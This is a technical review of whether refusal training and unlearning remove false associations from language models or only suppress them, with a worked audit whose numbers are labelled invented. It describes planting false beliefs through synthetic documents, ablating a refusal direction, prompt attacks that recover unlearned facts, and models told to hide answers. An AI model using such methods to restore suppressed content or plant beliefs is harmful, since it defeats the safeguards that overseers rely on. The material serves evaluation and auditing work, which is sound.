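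An auditor might find an advantage about as small as this 18%. The models had certainly learned the facts and still leaned towards the right answers before relearning began, yet they gained only a little. An audit of a few hallucinations could easily miss an effect of that size, so a result near zero wouldn't prove that a hallucination had been removed. Larger models and real hallucinations may behave differently, and Zhou's models forgot through training on other facts rather than through learning to refuse.

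For a refusal-tuned model, the auditor can use new falsehoods that closely match the old one. One falsehood might give Willenborg a wrong birthplace that the original model never named, such as Boston, to measure familiarity with him and with the question. Another might say that a different American player was born in New York, to measure familiarity with the answer. The auditor should teach each falsehood to a separate copy of the model, so that learning one doesn't make the next easier, and keep the wording and settings the same.

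Suppose the tuned model relearns the hallucinated answer "New York" for Willenborg in 20 steps and the control takes 200, so savings are 1 − 20/200 = 0.90. If the tuned model also learns the matched new falsehoods in 25 steps, savings relative to those are only 1 − 20/25 = 0.20. Most of the 0.90 then came from the tuned model's general readiness to learn such statements, perhaps because the control was poorly matched. If the new falsehoods took 180 steps instead, savings relative to them would be 0.89, and this readiness could explain very little of the result.

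The auditor should repeat the comparison over many falsehoods and several training runs. Zhou found that two models with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin within which he had planned to treat models as equivalent. A small gap between the tuned model and the control may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

Slow relearning can also be misleading, because suppression itself can slow relearning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that networks trained on an artificial grammar relearned most deleted rules faster than new networks learned them, but were slower than new networks on the lowest-level rules, because training first had to undo the suppression.

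## Why fine-tuning changes answers before it changes what is stored

Fine-tuning changes a model only while its responses differ from the training examples. The usual method pushes each response's logit up or down by the gap between its target probability (1 for the response in the example, 0 for all others) and its current one. In the earlier three-response example, the wrong answer starts at 87%, so the first push against it is 0.87. Once the refusal's logit has risen to 8, the wrong answer's probability is 5% and the push is only 0.05. After a model has learned to refuse, training therefore puts little pressure on the false association, even if that association is as strong as before.

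### Two speeds of forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues measured how long stored rules outlast the behaviour that depends on them. They invented a grammar in which one symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four levels the result is a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work out how a sequence was produced.

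They trained a small, 12.6-million-parameter language model on these sequences for a million steps. They then deleted three of each symbol's six pairs and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. They did not explicitly penalize the model for using a deleted pair.

They tracked two things during fine-tuning:

- **Generation.** The model wrote sequences, and the researchers counted how often these used a deleted rule.
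- **Representation.** The researchers took a permitted sequence, swapped one pair for a deleted pair with the same meaning, and compared the model's activations on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the pairs as equivalent.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output quickly fell from about a half to nearly zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. In between, the model almost never wrote a deleted pair but could still use one in its input to predict what came next. A linear probe fitted only on permitted sequences could still identify the symbol behind a deleted pair.

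When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence that used deleted rules, it wrote the second half almost entirely with permitted rules. An auditor who relied on such prompts would have wrongly concluded that the deleted rules were gone.

### Why the two speeds differ

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the parameters move. Adam, the training algorithm they use, makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. A parameter moves about ηt in t steps if its updates all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel out. Similarly, someone who takes 100 steps, each randomly forwards or backwards, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start.

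Moving a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps under a steady push but (d/η)² steps under random ones. If a steady push suppresses the rules and random drift erodes their representation, the learning rate should affect the two differently:

| Learning rate | Steps to suppress the rules | Steps to lose the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1× | 1× |
| Halved | 2× | 4× |
| Cut to a tenth | 10× | 100× |

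The results fitted this pattern at all three learning rates tried, which spanned a factor of ten. The researchers also ran a version that stopped pushing against tokens once they had become improbable enough. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low value, but the representation still faded on the same schedule, so continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the fading.

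If refusal training follows the same pattern, a low learning rate should leave more of a false association in place. At learning rate η, the answers change after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Over that many steps, random drift moves the parameters by an amount proportional to η × √(1/η), or √η, so a lower rate produces less drift. A developer who uses a low learning rate to protect a model's general abilities would therefore also preserve more of its false associations.

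Two common training settings affected how long the representation lasted but not how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, moves the parameters away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The representation disappeared sooner when this took less time than random drift. A pull towards the pretrained parameters made the representation last longer and, when strong enough, preserved it for the whole run. Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore differ in what they store, so an auditor should ask for the learning rate, the number of steps and both settings.

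The grammar experiment is another reason to distrust slow relearning as evidence of removal. In a single run, the model took longer to start using the deleted rules again the longer it had been fine-tuned, and this delay began to grow while the probe could still detect the rules.

### From the grammar to ordinary language

Luo and colleagues then trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, and fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly vanished from its output well before step 100, but the model's internal distinction between coherent French sentences and ones with shuffled words began to fade only after about that step.

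The model recovered French almost immediately when it was reintroduced at step 100. After 1,000 steps of English, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. A version with Turkish gave similar results.

The order of events was the same as in the grammar, but the stored knowledge began to disappear much sooner. Refusal training on 10,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 625 steps per pass, so it may run long enough to erase some stored knowledge. However, step counts don't transfer directly between models, and losing a language is different from losing one fact. In larger code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a single formatting style separated the two kinds of forgetting only in limited cases.

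### A feature below its threshold

A suppressed feature can also be lost in ways other than drift. In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied a network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one axis, so removing that axis to get rid of B would destroy A too. The network computes each output by adding a constant, called a bias, to a score and replacing any negative total with zero. For example, if B's score is 0.8 and its bias is −1, the output is zero, although the score still responds to B.

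The training changed only the output layer, teaching it to stop reporting B while still reporting the other features. Before this training, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it with an AUROC of 0.85. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. Restoring just B's bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.82.

Another intervention, ignoring the minus sign on negative totals, raised B's output without recovering B. The output rose more for inputs that contained only A. Steering could mislead an auditor in the same way if it made the model say "New York" for every tennis player.

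Training could not have removed B in this experiment, because the researchers had frozen the layer that represents it. When they let that layer train at the same rate as the output layer, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.50), and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.51. A more flexible probe still reached 0.72, but a small amount of noise in the activations reduced that to chance.

B's representation weakened because B interfered with the other features, not because of the penalty on B. B has to share four numbers with those features, so its presence disturbs their reconstruction, and training reduces the disturbance by weakening B. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, cut the strength of B's representation from 0.2 to 0.0025. When B never appeared in the training inputs, its strength did not change. By analogy, further training on true facts about tennis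 players might weaken the false link between Willenborg and New York if the link interferes with those facts. It would not weaken the link in this way if nothing in the training text activated it.

Samanta and colleagues caution that the model is small, the target is a known input, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of its old value. They don't claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way. Their result also depends on the hard threshold. With a smooth output function, training shrank B's output by about 95%, but the output still ranked inputs as well as before. The smooth function is closer to a language model's softmax, which never gives a response a probability of exactly zero.

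### What preference training left in place

The closest evidence from larger language models concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

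"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" identified a set of components in a language model that made toxic words more likely when active. Fine-tuning with DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 but left these components almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere in the network made them less active, and the researchers could bring the toxic output back by reactivating them. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability instead of removing it.

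Yang, Sondej and colleagues found this account incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In GPT-2 and three newer models, they set the most toxic components to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, about half of which pushed towards toxicity. They too found that the parameters had barely moved.

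Similar parameters before and after fine-tuning don't prove that a false association survived. If tiny changes across a network can halve its toxicity, equally tiny ones might remove a false birthplace. Comparing intermediate layers is a more direct test. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that the logit lens showed toxic words gaining probability from about layer 10 in Pythia-1B, both before and after DPO. This rise did not appear in a version trained with the paper's own method, which estimates how much individual training examples contribute to toxicity.

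The training objective affects how much fine-tuning changes a model's activations. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO made small, diffuse changes, while an objective designed to erase toxic representations made larger changes, concentrated on the toxic words. Standard refusal training does not include an objective designed to erase representations.

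*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly altered the probabilities of a response's first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation: the training signal is weak at later positions because the original model's predictions already fit there. For example, even an untuned model would probably continue with a refusal once a response has opened with "I'm sorry, but".

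Training doesn't have to be this shallow. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training models to reason about safety changed the output probabilities throughout the response. That is still little evidence of what the model stores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence is consistent with shallow training in selected models but does not show that post-training changes only style.

### How much of this applies to refusal training

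Refusal training in large models probably also changes answers before it changes what is stored. Whatever the model's size, the training signal against a wrong answer weakens once the model refuses. In the small networks, the bilingual model and the toxicity studies, behaviour changed while much of what produced it remained. Refusal training is also usually brief, and some of it, like that of Cheang and colleagues, trains only added parameters, so anyone who can remove them can restore the original model.

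The size of the gap is much less certain. The deleted rules in the grammar only stopped appearing, whereas refusal training directly trains the model against giving its old answer to each training question. This could weaken the link between Willenborg and New York before the model starts refusing.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model still understood a deleted rule in text it read, whereas an audit tests whether a person's name still leads to the wrong city. A grammar rule also affects a large share of sequences, far more than a birthplace does. The scaling with the learning rate is a good reason to inspect the training settings, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate when a large model will forget a hallucination.

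### Teaching the correct fact

Refusal examples don't contain the right answer. An alternative is to teach it through knowledge editing, which changes selected parameters to replace one fact with another. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that the old answer can return. After an edit changed who Llama 3 8B named as US president, the model answered the plain question correctly, but it went back to its original answer when the prompt also included the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The later attention layers had carried information about the old answer to the end of the prompt.

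Training on many documents changes stored knowledge more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared persuasive prompts, knowledge editing, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

The models trained on documents applied the planted facts to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly stuck to those facts even when told that their recent training had been false. Models given the facts only in a prompt often abandoned them under pressure, and edited models failed to use them consistently.

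A true correction might be easier to teach, because it agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. But a new belief can coexist with an old one. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. An auditor should therefore test for the old wrong answer as well as the new right one. When the training data left out the web text and the marker at the start of each document, the models also brought up the planted facts in response to unrelated questions.

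### Hallucinations caused by new facts

Teaching a model facts can create new errors. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
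|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 95% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |
| All parameters, no new facts | none | 96% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on the other known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. The last row shows that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

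The researchers trace it to interference between similar names. They taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names like "Bergadena" and others with codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. In their simplified account, a model stores each fact as a link from the subject's representation to its answer. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece then also changes its answer for Milan:

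change in Milan's score for Greece = strength of the update towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

Correcting Willenborg's birthplace could similarly make the model give Miami as the birthplace of other tennis players. An auditor should check the birthplaces of players with similar names and careers, including those the model used to get right.

Self-distillation limits this interference. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. Then, while the model learned the new facts, they penalised it for differences between its output probabilities and the copy's. Penalising parameter changes worked much less well.

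This protection would probably extend to false associations that the new training data doesn't correct, because the frozen copy has them too. Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer while changing almost none of its facts, which suggests that refusal training done this way would also mostly suppress hallucinations rather than remove them. The team didn't try either method on refusals or check whether old wrong answers survived among the newly learned facts.

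### Training answers the model can support

Another approach is to avoid teaching the model unfamiliar facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers in a fine-tuning dataset to match the knowledge in the base model, Qwen3-4B. For each factual claim in an answer, they used another model to generate five questions and sampled two answers to each question from the base model. They kept the claim if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a refusal.

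They tested the results by asking for biographies of 500 people:

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies refused | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36% | 56% |

Going by these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims halved. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

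In a further experiment, every training set had the same 302 refusals, but the sets differed in what share of the factual claims in their other answers was already part of the model's knowledge. The model refused to write 214 biographies when all of those claims were part of its knowledge, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. The effect of refusal examples depends heavily on the answers that accompany them, so an auditor who examines only the refusals in a training set could misjudge what the model learned from it.

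Rewriting the training answers can stop fine-tuning from encouraging guesses, but it doesn't correct what the model stored during pretraining. If the base model consistently contradicts a true claim because of a false association, rewriting deletes that claim from the training answer, which removes a chance to correct the model.

### Keeping the falsehood out of pretraining

The most thorough way to keep a model from storing an association is never to teach it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medical knowledge in models of up to about a billion parameters. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of the training text. In some models, they also used some of the removed documents to suppress medical knowledge, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps.

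They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model that had trained on everything. For the largest size, the results were:

| | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. The filtered model is roughly a control that never learned the material, although some medical content remained in its training text. Relative to this control, suppression during pretraining gives savings of about −19, which again probably reflects learned resistance.

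The side effects were mainly in neighbouring subjects. Performance on general text barely changed, but the largest model became worse at predicting correct answers to biology questions. This decline was somewhat larger with suppression than with filtering alone.

A single falsehood is harder to filter out of training data than a whole field such as medicine, because a model can produce the falsehood after training only on true text. Removing the true pages about Obama's years in Chicago would leave the model with less information about where he lived and worked.

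## A worked audit of one refusal-tuned model

Any one of the tests described so far can mislead, so an auditor should run several on the same models and compare the results. The audit below is an example, and all its numbers are invented.

### Building the three models

The auditor lists 1,000 minor tennis players whose birthplaces the base model doesn't know, and picks ten cities where none of them was born. Each player gets one of the ten at random as a false birthplace, so nothing about a name hints at its city. The auditor then makes three models:

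1. **Original.** Fine-tune the base model on documents that mention the false birthplaces. The documents should vary a good deal, because *Believe It or Not* found that variety helps a model to use a planted fact in new contexts.
2. **Tuned.** Fine-tune a copy of the original to answer "I don't know" to all 1,000 birthplace questions, mixed with questions it should still answer.
3. **Control.** Fine-tune the base model on the same documents without the false birthplaces, but with the ten cities mentioned elsewhere. Then give it the same refusal training. It knows the names and the cities but has never seen the false pairings.

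The refusal examples cover all 1,000 players because Cheang and colleagues found that refusal spreads poorly to associated hallucinations outside the training data. An auditor who wants to measure that spread can leave some players out of the refusal examples and report their results separately.

The auditor first checks that the tuned model still answers ordinary questions about as well as the original. The auditor runs the relearning test on separate copies of the models because the test changes their parameters.

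### The results, row by row

| | Original | Tuned | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer to a direct question | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Planted answer when forced to choose among ten | 92% | 88% | 10% |
| Two-way probe accuracy | 95% | 93% | 51% |
| Planted answer with refusal weakened internally | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Steps to relearn | not applicable | 15 | 150 |

On the direct question, refusal training cut false answers from 90% to 5%, 3 points above the control. A developer who ran only this test would report near-complete success.

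**Forced choice.** The model must pick one of the ten cities, which appear in a different order each time. The control picks the planted city 10% of the time, as blind guessing would. The tuned model exceeds the control by 78 points and the original exceeds it by 82, so about 95% of the effect remains after the training.

The probe predicts which of two cities is the planted one from the model's activations for a player. The auditor trains it on 800 players and tests it on the other 200, then rotates the groups until every player has been tested. Its accuracy on the control is no better than chance, so it can't be getting the answer from the names. Its accuracy on the tuned model is almost as high as on the original.

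**Weakened refusal.** The auditor computes a refusal direction from other questions and subtracts just enough of it to stop most refusals. The tuned model then names the planted city 80% of the time, compared with 3% for the control. The control's rate is lower than in the forced choice because it can now name any city. This result is the strongest evidence in the table, since the tuned model produces the exact falsehood without seeing it in a list or being trained further.

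**Relearning.** The auditor retrains each model on the planted falsehoods and counts the steps until the model gives at least half of them again. The original model never lost them, so relearning can't be measured for it. The tuned model's savings are 0.90. If another copy of the tuned model needs 140 steps to learn a new false city for each player, the savings relative to that count are 0.89, so the advantage is specific to the old answers.

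Refusal tuning suppressed this model's hallucinations but did not remove them. The tuned model resembles the control only when asked the direct question, which the refusal training targeted, and resembles the original model on every other test.

This verdict probably also applies to hallucinations from pretraining. If the audit had found removal instead, it would be less safe to generalize, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts planted by fine-tuning can be easier to remove.

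### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the control's 10% on 1,000 questions, this is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 8.1% and 11.9%.

To find the standard error of the difference between two models, the auditor squares each model's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root. The tuned model's 78-point excess in the forced choice has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Comparing the models question by question usually makes this margin smaller.

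The margin of error is larger when the questions are related. If the 1,000 facts were four facts about each of 250 players, and the model always kept or lost all four together, the effective sample size would be 250 and the margin on the 10% would be 3.7 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

These margins don't account for random variation between training runs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) retrained never-learned controls several times and found that the scores for individual facts could differ substantially between runs. The auditor should therefore train more than one control.

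### Published audits with a similar design

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran eight tests on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its score for continuing Harry Potter text was 77% lower than the original model's. But it answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well as the original, and on easy questions a probe could identify the right answer equally well from either model's activations.

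The study's relearning test is hard to interpret because it had no control in which a model had never learned the material. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought the model's score close to the original's, but the model could have learned the material again from those sentences.

The closest published match to the invented audit is *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026), which tested unlearning methods rather than refusal training. Kaleem trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, on the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to remove 48 of those facts. The control models were trained without those 48 facts.

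Kaleem also made models by freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones to forget, which ensured that the models were suppressing the facts. Kaleem couldn't distinguish these models from the control by asking questions (AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance), but could by using probes, the logit lens and relearning (0.65 to 1.00).

An auditor could make a similar model by training only the upper layers to refuse. If a test doesn't distinguish that model from the control, passing the test is no evidence that hallucinations were removed.

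The internal tests gave conflicting results for some of the real unlearning methods. RMU, which disrupts the activations for the material to be forgotten, lowered the probe score to the control's level in Qwen3 (0.50 to 0.54), but relearning still clearly separated the model from the control (0.82). NPO, which trains against the old answers, showed the same pattern more weakly, with relearning scores of 0.58 to 0.61 in Qwen3. With only 48 people, a single score that close to 0.5 could be due to chance, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on just one control.

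### A second model whose tests disagree

Suppose another developer gives a copy of the same original model a much longer course of refusal training, and the auditor gets these results:

| | Original | First tuned | Second tuned | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice among ten | 92% | 88% | 12% | 10% |
| Two-way probe | 95% | 93% | 70% | 51% |
| Steps to relearn | not applicable | 15 | 40 | 150 |

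In the forced choice, the second model is 2 points above the control, with a margin of error of 2.7, so there is no detectable excess, though the true excess could be nearly 5 points. The probe is 19 points above the control, with a margin of error of 4.2, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Familiarity with the names or cities is also unlikely to explain it, because the control was exposed to both. Savings are 1 − 40/150 = 0.73.

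Training seems to have greatly weakened the association's effect on answers without removing the association. Unlike the first tuned model, which kept the association nearly intact, this one no longer picks the planted city even when it has to choose. But two of the three tests still detect more of the association than in the control, and this trace may help it return.

The strength of that verdict depends on how quickly the second model learns the new false cities. If it takes 140 steps, the savings relative to them are 0.71, and relearning strongly supports the verdict. If it takes 45, the savings are only 0.11, and almost all the evidence for the verdict comes from the probe.

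The rise from 15 to 40 steps doesn't measure how much of the association was lost, because longer training can itself slow relearning, as in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*.

The probe may also have found information that the model doesn't use. To check, the auditor can weaken refusal in the middle layers. If the planted city then reappears in 30% of answers, against 3% for the control, the model can still use the association, which is evidence for suppression.

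### From results to a verdict

A clear excess over the control on one sound test outweighs null results on the others, because any test can miss an association that exists. Positive evidence is strongest when the model gives the planted answer in a free response. It is weaker when the model picks that answer in a forced choice, weaker still when the model relearns it faster than it learns matched new falsehoods, and weakest when only a probe detects it.

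A null result is evidence of removal only if the same test finds the association in the original model and the tuned model can still answer ordinary questions. In the table below, "answers" are those the model gives in a forced choice or when refusal is weakened.

| Planted answers | Probe | Relearning | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above control | Any result | Any result | Suppression |
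| Same as control | Above control | Faster | A weakened association, not removal |
| Same as control | Same as control | Faster | A possible trace in the parameters, so no claim of removal |
| Same as control | Above control | Same or slower | Information that the model may not use |
| Same as control | Same as control | Same | Removal, as far as these tests can show |
| Same as control | Same as control | Slower | No trace found, but firm refusal may be hiding one |
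| Below control | Any result | Any result | Avoidance of the old answer, not removal |

The last row applies because a model that never learned a false birthplace should not give that city an unusually low probability. Kaleem found that every unlearned model gave the forgotten city a much lower probability than the control did, including models that passed the probe test. Some of this drop was general damage, since probabilities usually fell for people the models had never learned about too, but they fell further for the forgotten people. In a refusal-tuned model, the auditor should compare the planted city's probability with those of the other nine cities.

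If the planted falsehood replaced a fact that the model once knew, the auditor should also record what the model answers after unlearning. *RESTOR* (2024) sorts unlearning results by whether the correct answer returns, the false one stays, or a new wrong answer appears. NPO often brought back the correct answer, while gradient ascent often produced new errors. Counting only the falsehoods that disappeared would score these two results as equally good.

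### With outputs only, or without a control

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can still show suppression if the planted answer returns more often than in the control. But finding no excess doesn't support a claim of removal, as Kaleem's deliberately suppressed models show.

Even access to output probabilities may not be enough to tell suppression from removal. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers and left the rest of the model intact. In 12 of 45 trials, the altered model passed every test that didn't involve further training or inspecting its internals. They recommend reporting "uncertified" when the evidence can't support a verdict, and an auditor who can see only outputs should do so for every null result.

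Most natural hallucinations have no never-learned control. Yang and Yeung's substitute is a set of similar facts that nobody taught the model. For each fact, they compute:

change = surprise in the treated model − surprise in the model before it learned the facts

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the changes for the forgotten facts are clearly lower than those for the never-taught facts, some knowledge remains. The test correctly rejected the model from before unlearning in all 45 trials and accepted the retrained control in 44.

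The audit needs enough never-taught facts to rule out chance. With four forgotten facts and four never-taught ones, even a perfect separation would happen by chance once in 70 tries, compared with once in 4,845 if there were 16 never-taught facts. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 models at a time, so they needed the probability of a chance result to be at most one in 400.

Passing the test is weak evidence of removal, since only 28% of the models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent. The test also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the falsehood, and no such copy exists if the model learned it early in pretraining. Nor does the test work when a model can partly infer the answers. On one benchmark where this was possible, it rejected every candidate.

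*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's activations to identify which of several listed answers the model represents as correct. When eight models were instructed to hide answers they had learned, the method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On baseline questions, whose answers the models had never learned, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. An audit of hallucinations would look for the original model's false answer instead of the correct one.

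After unlearning, recognition fell to the baseline. Dingeto calls this erasure but accepts that further training may bring some of the knowledge back, as happened with RMU in Kaleem's study. Without a never-learned control, then, an auditor may be able to show suppression but can't establish removal.

If the auditor has neither a control nor access to the model's internals, only very specific answers are informative. If the same wrong birthday reappears, down to the exact day, that is good evidence of suppression, because a guess would match it about once in 365 tries. The reappearance of "New York" is not good evidence, because a guess could easily match it.

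### Mistakes that produce a wrong verdict

Most of these mistakes show up in the original model or the control, so the auditor should run every test on those two first.

- **Mistaking damage for removal.** In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an intervention lowered a model's score on cybersecurity questions, but it also left 91% of the responses empty. The sign is that the model gives blank answers or fails ordinary questions.
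- **Teaching the answers during the test.** Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, optimised a piece of text to put before each question. It raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had not been through unlearning. They also fine-tuned a model on questions about some invented authors and found that it improved on questions about others it had never seen. The sign is that the control improves too.
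- **Relying on one answer format.** Feng and colleagues found that a prompt attack appeared to recover 53.9% of the answers when the model chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The sign is a verdict that changes with the format.
- **Testing only the wording used in training.** Yang and Yeung found that some models matched the control on the trained wordings but still partly knew the forgotten facts when the wording changed. The sign is a gap between old and new wordings.
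- **Reading a probe below chance as removal.** After one treatment, Rupa and Andy found that a new probe misclassified every test passage, so reversing its answers made them all correct. The sign is accuracy far below 50%. Allowing for reversal also raises the score that chance can reach, so the auditor should apply the same rule to shuffled labels.
- **Setting a fixed pass mark.** Yang and Yeung's retrained control met their original set of limits in only 1 of 45 trials. The sign is that the control fails.
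- **Missing a software fault.** An error in how Kaleem's earlier code padded prompts made GPT-2 appear to know 38% of the planted facts when it knew all of them. The sign is that the original model fails questions it should answer easily.
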